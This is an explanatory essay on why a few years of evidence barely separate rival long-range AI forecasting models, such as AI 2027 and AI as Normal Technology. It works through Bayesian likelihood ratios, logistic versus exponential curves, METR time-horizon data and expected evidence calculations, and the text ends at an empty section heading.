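# Why near-term evidence barely discriminates between rival long-horizon AI models

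## Long-range models of AI and how evidence weighs them

A long-range model of AI progress is an explicit account of how AI systems will improve over years or decades and affect the economy and society. Some are computer simulations and others are arguments in prose. People use them to judge how soon transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their forecasts range from upheaval within a decade to several decades of gradual change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions.

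Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Sarma and colleagues separate the first appearance of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in products and from its measurable effects on productivity and jobs. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. But a real disagreement about causes remains, and a few more years of evidence may do little to settle it, because rival models often predict much the same data for those years.

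### What goes into a model and what comes out

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a simulation small enough to describe in a paragraph. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he fed in two forecasts. One was of human labour in AI research, which he let double every year until 2029, and the other of computing power, which he let grow 2.6-fold a year until then and more slowly afterwards. At the centre of the model is an equation for the output of AI research, R:

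R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power are worth. Research makes AI software more efficient. More efficient software and more computing power make AI more capable, which raises f and so raises R again. Kwa ran the model many times, drawing values at random from ranges he describes as basically educated guesses. The runs gave a spread of dates for when AI would automate 99% of AI research and development, with a median in 2032. Larger simulations also rely on guesses. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 adjustable numbers, compared with eight in Kwa's model, and the group states that only some of the values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

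The term L / (1 − f) is an example of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. If AI does half of the tasks almost instantly, people have twice as much time for the other half, and the uplift is 2. If AI does a quarter of them, the uplift is 1.33. Kwa assumed that the true figure for January 2026 was between these two values. Uplift in one kind of work does not carry over in full to another, so a reported uplift means little unless one knows which kind of work it refers to. For example, with α at 0.25, which is inside Kwa's range, doubling the effective labour multiplies research output by only 2^0.25, or about 1.19, because the computing power for experiments has not also doubled.

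Two people can accept Kwa's equations and still disagree about the value of α, a parameter (an adjustable number in the model). If one person instead thinks the equations leave out an important cause or connect the causes wrongly, they disagree about the model's structure, or the form of its equations.

A simpler example shows the difference between changing a model's parameters and changing its structure. Forecasters often summarise AI ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it by finding out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having AI systems try the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose that the time horizon has just doubled in six months. In one model,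 every later doubling also takes six months. Changing six months to four would change a parameter but not the model's structure. In another model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, which adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the time horizon passes every finite length within five years of the start of the first doubling, which cannot happen with any constant doubling time.

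In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project puts about 90% of his weight on this model, although he measures the shrinkage against the computing power and software efficiency that go into AI rather than calendar time. His reason is mainly conceptual. At some point AI should outdo people at tasks of any length, and a curve that has to reach infinity must bend upwards first. The rate at which the doubling time shrinks is also a parameter. If it is zero, the model becomes exponential, so the line between a model's structure and its parameters depends partly on how the modeller writes the equations.

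### The feedback family and the bottleneck family

Two works of April 2025, published within two weeks of each other, became the standard statements of the opposing views.

In a feedback model, AI automates AI research and speeds up progress enough that capability rises rapidly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a dated scenario and predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the following decade than the industrial revolution had. In the scenario, a leading company's AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027, and AI surpasses people at every task before the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

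Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain that their scenario's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and that the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound only in 2027. So for more than a year and a half after publication, the compounding that distinguishes their model from others contributed little to its predictions, and anyone could have extended the same trends without believing in it.

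In a bottleneck model, real-world testing, adoption or scarce inputs keep AI's effects gradual. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to have transformative effects over decades. In their account, AI passes through invention, product development, adoption and the slow adjustment of organisations and laws, and each stage has to wait for lessons from use in the next. Steve Newman gives an example in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft. The chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, took three hours to become better than any human in history, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars, which had to learn on real streets,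 are the product of some twenty years of development.

The bottleneck view is a framework built on argument, with no equations to simulate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place its core in a causal account of how AI affects society, not in any particular forecast. Asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and they regard the framework as partly a recommendation. These choices are reasonable, but they complicate comparison with a rival model, because weighing evidence between two models requires a probability from each, and an outsider often has to guess the framework's.

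Both sides agree that their disagreement is deep. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Lifland's group calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" and expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a loop would still run into limits outside the AI, such as the need for real-world feedback, though they say they are more likely to be wrong if the loop occurs.

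### How an observation changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a new observation on the comparison. Call the models A and B and the observation E. The probability of A after seeing E is P(E given A) × P(A) / P(E), and the formula for B is the same with B in place of A. Divide one by the other and P(E) drops out:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds between the models before the observation, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under A divided by its probability under B. If the prior odds are even, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 makes the posterior odds 1.2 to 1, or about 55 to 45, and hardly anyone would change a plan over that. A ratio of 20 makes them 20 to 1, or about 95 to 5.

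Likelihood ratios multiply, so long chains of evidence are easier to track in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two, and a ratio of 8 is three. Bits from separate observations add up, provided that each ratio accounts for what the earlier observations already revealed. A ratio of 1.2 is worth about a quarter of a bit and a ratio of 20 about 4.3 bits, so it would take seventeen independent observations of the weaker kind, all favoring the same model, to match one of the stronger.

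A good prediction record is not enough to favour a model over its rival, because the rival may have predicted just as well. Suppose both models assigned 80% to an advance to which most observers assigned 10%, and the advance happened. Each model gains three bits of evidence over the common view, and people would be right to take both more seriously. But the likelihood ratio between the two models is 80 to 80, so their relative odds do not change. The same is true of shocks. If an event to which both models assigned 5% happens, both have predicted poorly, but the odds between them stay the same.

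The opposite mistake is to dismiss an observation because it "fits both models". A result with 60% probability under one model and 30% under the other is consistent with both, but it still provides one bit of evidence for the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of GPT-5, the OpenAI model whose 2025 release disappointed many people, shows how easy it is to overlook half of the likelihood ratio. They wrote that the disappointment should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their framework therefore gives roughly equal probabilities to a strong release and a weak one. But the likelihood ratio also depends on the rival model, so a framework can gain support from an outcome it did not predict if its rival gave that outcome a lower probability.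 Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bottleneck model gave a disappointing release a 50% chance and the feedback model, which requires capabilities to keep improving, gave it 30%. The ratio is then 5 to 3 in favour of the bottleneck model, which moves even odds to about 63 to 37. For a single product, the true gap is probably much smaller.

The odds form is also limited because it compares two models without showing whether either is right. The ratio can be 20 in favour of one even when both are badly wrong and a third model, which nobody has written down, is correct.

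### The strong and the weak form of the thesis

The claim that near-term evidence barely discriminates between the families has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, no observation separates them until very advanced AI arrives, so every likelihood ratio before then is 1 or nearly 1.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, followed a failed search for near-term disagreements. In it, both camps accepted that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in return that if such systems are developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The test both sides recognise is therefore almost the same event as the outcome they dispute. In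 *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan similarly defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself.

The joint essay allows an exception to the strong form of this claim. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen say they expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last stretch is long. If they are right, there should be something to observe during that stretch.

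A single interim observation with a likelihood ratio well away from 1 would refute the strong form. The weak form holds only that there is little evidence, and whether that is too little depends on how far apart people's initial estimates are. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) recorded two positions in late November 2026. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, put the chance at around 20%. In odds, that is more than 1 to 1 compared with about 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 4, or two bits, would bring Erdil to even odds. Someone who starts at 2% would need a ratio of 49, or about five and a half bits, to reach even odds.

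## Why different growth curves start out alike

A likelihood ratio moves far from 1 only when the two models predict different data. Growth curves with opposite endings can predict nearly the same data for years, and their equations show why. Let y be a measure of AI ability, such as the time horizon, let t be time, and let y′ be the speed at which y grows. Much of the dispute about AI's long-run course comes down to three equations:

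- exponential growth: y′ = k·y
- logistic growth: y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L)
- hyperbolic growth: y′ = k·y^r, with r greater than 1

An exponential curve rises by the same percentage in every period. Its formula is y = y₀·e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting level and k is the growth rate, and its doubling time is constant at about 0.69/k. It has no ceiling, but y is finite on every date.

A logistic curve has a ceiling, L, and y grows at a rate proportional to y(1 − y/L). While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows toward zero with it. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid, and is steepest at its midpoint, where y is half of L.

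A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a finite time, t*. With r = 2, its solution is y = y₀/(1 − t/t*), where t* = 1/(k·y₀), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With r closer to 1, doubling times shorten more gradually. An r of about 1.15 gives the superexponential curve described earlier, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

Dividing each equation by y gives the growth rate, y′/y. This rate is constant on the exponential curve, falls as y rises on the logistic curve, and increases with y on the hyperbolic one. A forecaster can measure this rate only at levels y has already reached, but the long run depends on the rate at levels y has yet to reach. To estimate that rate, the forecaster has to assume a form for the equation.

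Early on, assuming the wrong curve reduces accuracy very little. Suppose the superexponential curve and an exponential one both start with a six-month doubling. After 16 months, the superexponential curve has doubled three times and the exponential about 2.7 times. The superexponential curve is then only 22% higher, even though it goes to infinity less than four years later.

### How far a logistic curve falls short

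For the logistic curve, the gap has an exact size. The solution of the logistic equation is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the midpoint. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve all but coincides with a pure exponential, E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing y by E gives 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))). Working out 1 − y/L gives the same expression, so

y = E × (1 − y/L)

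The logistic curve therefore falls below its own early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. Even a 50% gap is less conspicuous than it sounds when a quantity doubles every few months, because the logistic curve reaches its midpoint only one doubling time later than the exponential would have reached the same level.

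In practice the shortfall is harder to see than the identity suggests, because a forecaster has to estimate the early exponential, E, from the same noisy data. Fitting a slightly lower value of k hides part of the shortfall.

### Why early data cannot identify an S-curve

The identity holds only for the logistic curve, and real processes may slow down differently. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) write the general S-curve as y′ = k·H(y)·y in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The damping function H starts at 1 when y is zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. For a logistic curve, H is the straight line 1 − y/L, but other functions also produce an S. Early data reveal a lot about k but little or nothing about the later part of H, which determines the ceiling.

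The simplest example from Sandberg and his co-authors is H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L). H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so the curve is a pure exponential up to that point. They drew such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and each follows the same exponential until it reaches half its own ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below half the lowest ceiling could not distinguish the curves. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different parameter values generate the same data. A logistic curve, by contrast, is already 50% below its early exponential when it reaches half its ceiling.

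Even if nothing in the world slows down so abruptly, a mixture of populations can produce much the same effect. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which 10% of people belong to one group and 90% to another, with different immunity and incubation periods. Two versions with different settings gave the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply. They compare this to new technologies, where early data come entirely from innovators and early adopters. If the majority behaves differently, those data contain no information about where adoption will level off. This matters for the bottleneck model because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is largely about the organisations that have yet to adapt to AI.

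The exact logistic is an exception only when the measurements contain no noise. Any stretch of the curve then determines the rest, and three measurements are enough to find its three unknowns, k, L and t₀. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 can pass through 0.9901, 1.9608 and 3.8462 at equal intervals, and solving for the ceiling from these three values gives 100. If the last measurement is 1% too low, the calculated ceiling is 49, and if it is 1% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling at all.

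Knowing something about the process besides the data helps in estimating a curve's ceiling. In one test, Sandberg and his co-authors took five noisy points from the lower half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. This result is less impressive than it looks because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value.

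Fits to early data also tend to err by placing the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Since the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, papers have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper projected about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, but the actual number was at least ten times as high little more than a year later. Sandberg and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to treat a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound in most cases.

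AI forecasts can show the same pattern. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of famous AI systems up to 2023. They estimated that the current wave grew fastest around 2024, just after their data ended.

### METR's trend

The best-known data on AI's growth come from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a time horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. That is almost twelve doublings, averaging about seven months each. An exponential with only two parameters fitted very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly, so the data did exclude some shapes. A hyperbola with r = 2 halves its doubling time with each doubling, which would be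 easy to detect over twelve doublings.

Kwa and his co-authors did not fit a more elaborate curve because they thought 12 models were too few to support extra parameters. They considered a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, which includes the ordinary exponential as a special case. They also considered a logistic curve. Its early part looks like an exponential, they wrote, and without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether a plateau will come. Elsewhere they argue, as Lifland does, that the trend must bend upwards if anyone builds an AI that can do tasks of any length.

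The trend has since steepened. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace they grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace.

A superexponential curve would produce a shorter doubling time, but so would a switch from one exponential to a steeper one. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to take many actions in sequence might have sped up growth from 2024, and that this could be a one-time gain. The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the doubling time for the whole period since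 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In a statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten. The best models crossed most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes between late 2023 and late 2024, so some of the fast growth in that period probably came from the unevenness of the scale. This does not readily explain rapid growth in time horizons of many hours.

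The acceleration looks real, but which curve it belongs to remains open. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long people need for each task through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

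### A plateau that AI had already passed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau just as well as exponential growth. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, the latest from November 2025. The best fit put the curve's midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

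The comparison is lopsided, as the paper acknowledges. The logistic curve has three parameters and the exponential two, and the paper judged both on the data used to fit them. It also fitted the logistic curve by minimising errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two for a model with a two-minute horizon misses by a minute or two, while one that is wrong by 10% for a model with a two-hour horizon misses by 12 minutes. Minimising errors in minutes therefore makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models, which happened to lie near a straight line on an ordinary scale, as the middle of an S-curve does.

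A logistic curve plateaus at twice its midpoint value, so the date of the midpoint determines the height of the plateau. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's measurements on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes close to both plateaus at roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

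METR had measured a longer time horizon before the paper appeared. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from 3 January, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model missing from the Pennsylvania group's data. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test Opus 4.6, so the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the ceiling. By November the longest time horizon was more than seven times the ceiling, though on different tasks.

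Ge and colleagues' second model, which had more theory behind it, treated an AI system's ability as the product of two S-curves. One curve represented the underlying language model, with a midpoint in November 2024, and the other represented its training in step-by-step reasoning, with a midpoint in June 2026. They proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints can keep growing rapidly up to the last midpoint and then stop. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each factor stops contributing when it levels off, so the product viewed alone looks like a long exponential that slowly weakens.

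In the simplified version behind the proof, the doubling time can only lengthen, whereas METR's has shortened. The fitted version is more flexible because the reasoning factor enters partway through. Its projection matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Cotra estimated that the older trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, so 27 hours in November is above that exponential and even further above the flattening curve.

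Ge and colleagues had presented both curves as plausible, said that the data alone could not decide between them, and allowed that a new breakthrough could restart growth. So the measurements count against their particular plateaus more than against their general idea. The measurements are also little evidence against the bottleneck model, which doesn't require a ceiling on time horizons.

### Near and distant ceilings

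The shortfall identity shows which ceilings METR's current trend could reveal. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 3.6 months and is now 27 hours. The table shows how far in time the curve would lag behind its early exponential for various ceilings.

| Ceiling, in hours of human work | Share of ceiling reached | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 50% | 110 days |
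| 108 | 25% | 45 days |
| 270 | 10% | 17 days |
| 540 | 5% | 8 days |
| 2,700 | 1% | under 2 days |

If the time horizon had a ceiling of 54 hours, its current growth rate would be half the early one, and the doubling time would have lengthened to more than seven months. A few more measurements would reveal that slowdown. A ceiling of 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work, would so far have put the time horizon less than two days behind an endless exponential. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so nobody could detect that delay, and the likelihood ratio between the two curves would be very close to 1. Yet an AI that stalls at projects of a week or two would affect the economy very differently from one that stalls at projects of more than a year.

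So data can rule out a nearby ceiling but not a distant one, and ruling out a nearby one requires assuming that growth slows gradually. On the curves that stay exponential up to half the ceiling, a ceiling of 54 hours would not have affected growth yet. If growth stopped more suddenly, the ceiling could be just above today's level. Without an assumption about how growth slows, the data exclude only ceilings that AI has already passed, such as the one at 3 to 3.7 hours.

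### Explosive growth that meets a limit

Feedback models run into the same difficulty. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies the equation A′ = f(A), in which AI's ability A determines how fast A improves. All three growth equations are special cases. At level A, a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). If the sum of these times from today's level to infinity is finite, it gives the time left until the explosion. If the sum is infinite, A may grow extremely fast but never reaches infinity.

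That total depends on f at every level, however high, but measurements cover only a finite range. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts increasing returns, where doubling A more than doubles A′, as limited evidence for one.

Suppose, to take his example, that some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the equation A′ = k·A^r, a rising growth rate means that growth is hyperbolic, so A becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outgrows any exponential but stays finite at every date. The three months of data fit both this curve and a hyperbolic one.

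Ord doubts that any real process would reach infinity, mainly because of what he calls the generation time, which is how long AI takes to complete one round of improving its successor. If each round needs some minimum time, which he thinks is likely, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Designing better software around a model can take seconds, but designing better initial training takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

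In his picture of a plausible explosion, ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper, and eventually levels off towards a ceiling. During the superexponential phase, a hyperbola could fit the data closely. The data would not yet show the minimum generation time or the ceiling, just as early data from an S-curve don't show its ceiling.

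Growth that eventually reaches a limit can still have large effects. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the current level, growth may be hyperbolic for only a short period and still cover an enormous range of abilities. Change can also be rapid without a new shape of curve. If AI made progress ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress at the old pace would take a year.

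Ord also questions the use of time horizons for spotting an explosion. He compares them to engineers' measure of mean time between failures, which becomes infinite at 100% reliability. An AI could therefore reach an infinite time horizon on METR's kind of task and still lack skills that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning on the job. A feedback model requires AI to improve at everything that holds back AI research, so a time horizon rising towards infinity would be weaker evidence for such a model than it would look on a graph.

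## How much a few years of data can shift the odds

Two models whose curves start out alike still differ slightly, and even a slight difference can shift the odds between them if the measurements are precise enough. Before any data arrive, a forecaster can calculate how large that shift could be. It depends on what each model predicts, how large the measurement error is, and how freely each model's numbers can be adjusted afterwards.

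### The expected log likelihood ratio

Nobody knows a likelihood ratio until the observation is in, but anyone with two explicit models can calculate what it will be on average. Assume that model B is true. For each possible outcome x, take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of B. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under B:

D = Σ P_B(x) × ln(P_B(x) / P_A(x))

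This is the expected log likelihood ratio, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a quantity that varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.72. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise, so when their predictions differ, observations favour the true model on average, although a single one can favour the false model.

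The formula becomes very simple when both forecasts have the same normal (bell-shaped) error. Let A predict a, let B predict b, and let σ be the standard deviation of the error. The log likelihood ratio for an observation x is then ((x − a)² − (x − b)²) / 2σ². If B is true, x equals b plus an error that averages zero, and the expression averages out to

D = (b − a)² / 2σ²

The expected evidence from one observation is the squared gap between the forecasts divided by twice the error variance. A gap of one standard deviation of the error therefore gives half a nat, and a gap a tenth as large gives a hundredth as much. Evidence from separate observations adds up if their errors are independent.

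A total of D corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^D. If the errors are normal, this is the median ratio, so half the time the data will favour B more strongly than that.

### A constant doubling time against a shrinking one

In model A, the time horizon doubles at a constant rate. In model B, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a superexponential form that AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* also used. Both start with the same doubling time, called a period here and used as the unit of time.

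Progress is easiest to count in doublings since the start. After t periods, A predicts t doublings. Under B, n doublings take 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) periods, so B predicts ln(1 − t/10) / ln 0.9 doublings after t periods. That number goes to infinity as t approaches ten. After three periods, A predicts 3 doublings and B about 3.4. After six, A predicts 6 and B about 8.7.

Suppose someone measures the time horizon once per period, starting at time zero, with a standard error of one doubling. A typical measurement is then off by roughly a factor of two. The first two measurements don't help distinguish A from B, because A and B agree exactly at zero and at one period. At two periods the gap is 0.118 doublings, which provides 0.118² / 2, or 0.007 nats, of evidence. At three periods the gap is 0.385 doublings, which provides 0.074 nats. The four measurements together provide 0.08 nats.

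The table continues the calculation, assuming B is true. The columns headed "A fixed" keep A's original level and rate, while those headed "A refitted" use newly fitted values.

| Periods elapsed | Doublings under B | Nats, A fixed | Ratio, A fixed | Nats, A refitted | Ratio, A refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.009 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
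| 6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 205 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 15 | 3.7 million | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 15.3 | 42 | about 10¹⁸ | 5.1 | 166 |

With A fixed, three periods of data move even odds to about 52 to 48, and the evidence is so weak that it favours the wrong model 42% of the time. After six periods, the typical likelihood ratio is 205, and the chance that the evidence favours the wrong model falls to 5%. Doubling the number of periods multiplies the expected evidence by 66.

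The last measurement, at six periods, supplies 68% of the evidence accumulated over all six periods, and the last two measurements together supply 92%. A forecaster who sees no sign of B in the first three periods has therefore learned almost nothing about whether B is true, but could be close to certain three periods later.

### What refitting does to the evidence

If growth were faster than predicted, most people who believe in constant doubling would still call it exponential and shorten their estimate of the doubling time. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so refitting A means choosing the line closest to B's curve.

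With six periods of data, the best line rises by 1.43 doublings per period instead of 1 and starts about half a doubling lower. It stays within 0.61 doublings of B's curve at all seven measurements, whereas the original line ended 2.7 doublings away. The expected evidence falls from 5.3 nats to 0.5, and the typical ratio falls from 205 to 1.6. With three periods of data, the expected evidence falls from 0.08 nats to 0.009, which is too little to notice.

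Most of the loss of evidence for B comes from letting A change its rate. If A may change only its level, 3.1 nats remain after six periods, a ratio of about 21. If A may change its rate within limits, the result depends on the limits its supporters set beforehand. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the period is 207 days, A's best-fitting line implies a doubling time of 145 days, well outside that interval. If A's supporters had agreed in advance to go no lower than 166 days, their line would fit less well, and the evidence for B would be 0.96 nats, a ratio of 2.6.

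Even the refitted figures favor B in one respect. They compare B's curve with the closest line, but in practice people fit the line to noisy measurements, so it also follows some of the noise. Each freely fitted parameter raises A's score by half a nat on average. With two such parameters, A would on average score half a nat better than B after six periods, even though B is true. A fair comparison has to correct for A's flexibility, which averaging over the parameter values does.

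Refitting A delays the evidence against it but doesn't remove it, because no straight line can follow a curve that keeps bending upwards. After eight periods, the evidence against a refitted A is about as strong as the evidence against a fixed A after six. This delay matters because B's curve is by then only two periods from infinity.

Erdil, for example, would need a ratio of 4 to reach even odds on an intelligence explosion before 2029. In a dispute between models A and B, the data would reach that ratio before the end of the fifth period if A were kept fixed, but would take almost seven periods if A were refitted.

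Real models also predict a wider range of outcomes than A and B do. In the updated version of its time-horizon model, AI 2027 gave Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder as 2026 to 2052. A model with such a wide range gives any one observation a modest probability, and its predictions overlap with its rival's for longer than a single curve would.

### Precision counts as the square

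The error variance stands in the denominator of D, so halving the error multiplies the evidence by four, exactly as taking four times as many independent measurements would. If the error in the example shrinks from one doubling to a quarter of a doubling, every total rises sixteenfold:

| Data and treatment of A | Ratio with an error of one doubling | Ratio with an error of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
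| Three periods, A fixed | 1.08 | 3.7 |
| Three periods, A refitted | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Six periods, A fixed | 205 | about 10³⁷ |
| Six periods, A refitted | 1.6 | about 3,000 |

With better measurement, six periods of data can distinguish A from B even if A is refitted, but three periods still can't, because a refitted A nearly matches B. The ratio of 10³⁷ is not credible because it assumes that errors are exactly normal. If a fault in the scale has even a 1% chance of producing the numbers B predicts when A is true, the ratio cannot exceed 100.

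Actual measurements of time horizons fall between these two cases or near the worse one. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans 2.1 doublings. A normal 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error is a little over half a doubling. On the old tasks, the interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, which implies a standard error of 0.9 doublings. Among other changes, METR had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the square rule, a measurement of that model on the revised tasks provides 2.8 times as much evidence as one on the old tasks.

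The gain did not last, because the newest AI could soon do most of the tasks. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the interval Cotra gave for it again implies an error of roughly one doubling. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

Some of this error is less harmful than it looks. Kwa and colleagues noted that the errors are highly correlated between AI systems, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every system's estimate. Such an error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so it weakens the evidence no more than fitting A's level to the data would. This shared error can be large. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would lengthen the estimated time horizons by 28 to 47%, or up to about half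 a doubling. Uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If that extra width were all independent error, it would remove about a quarter of the evidence.

### Faster progress and harder measurement

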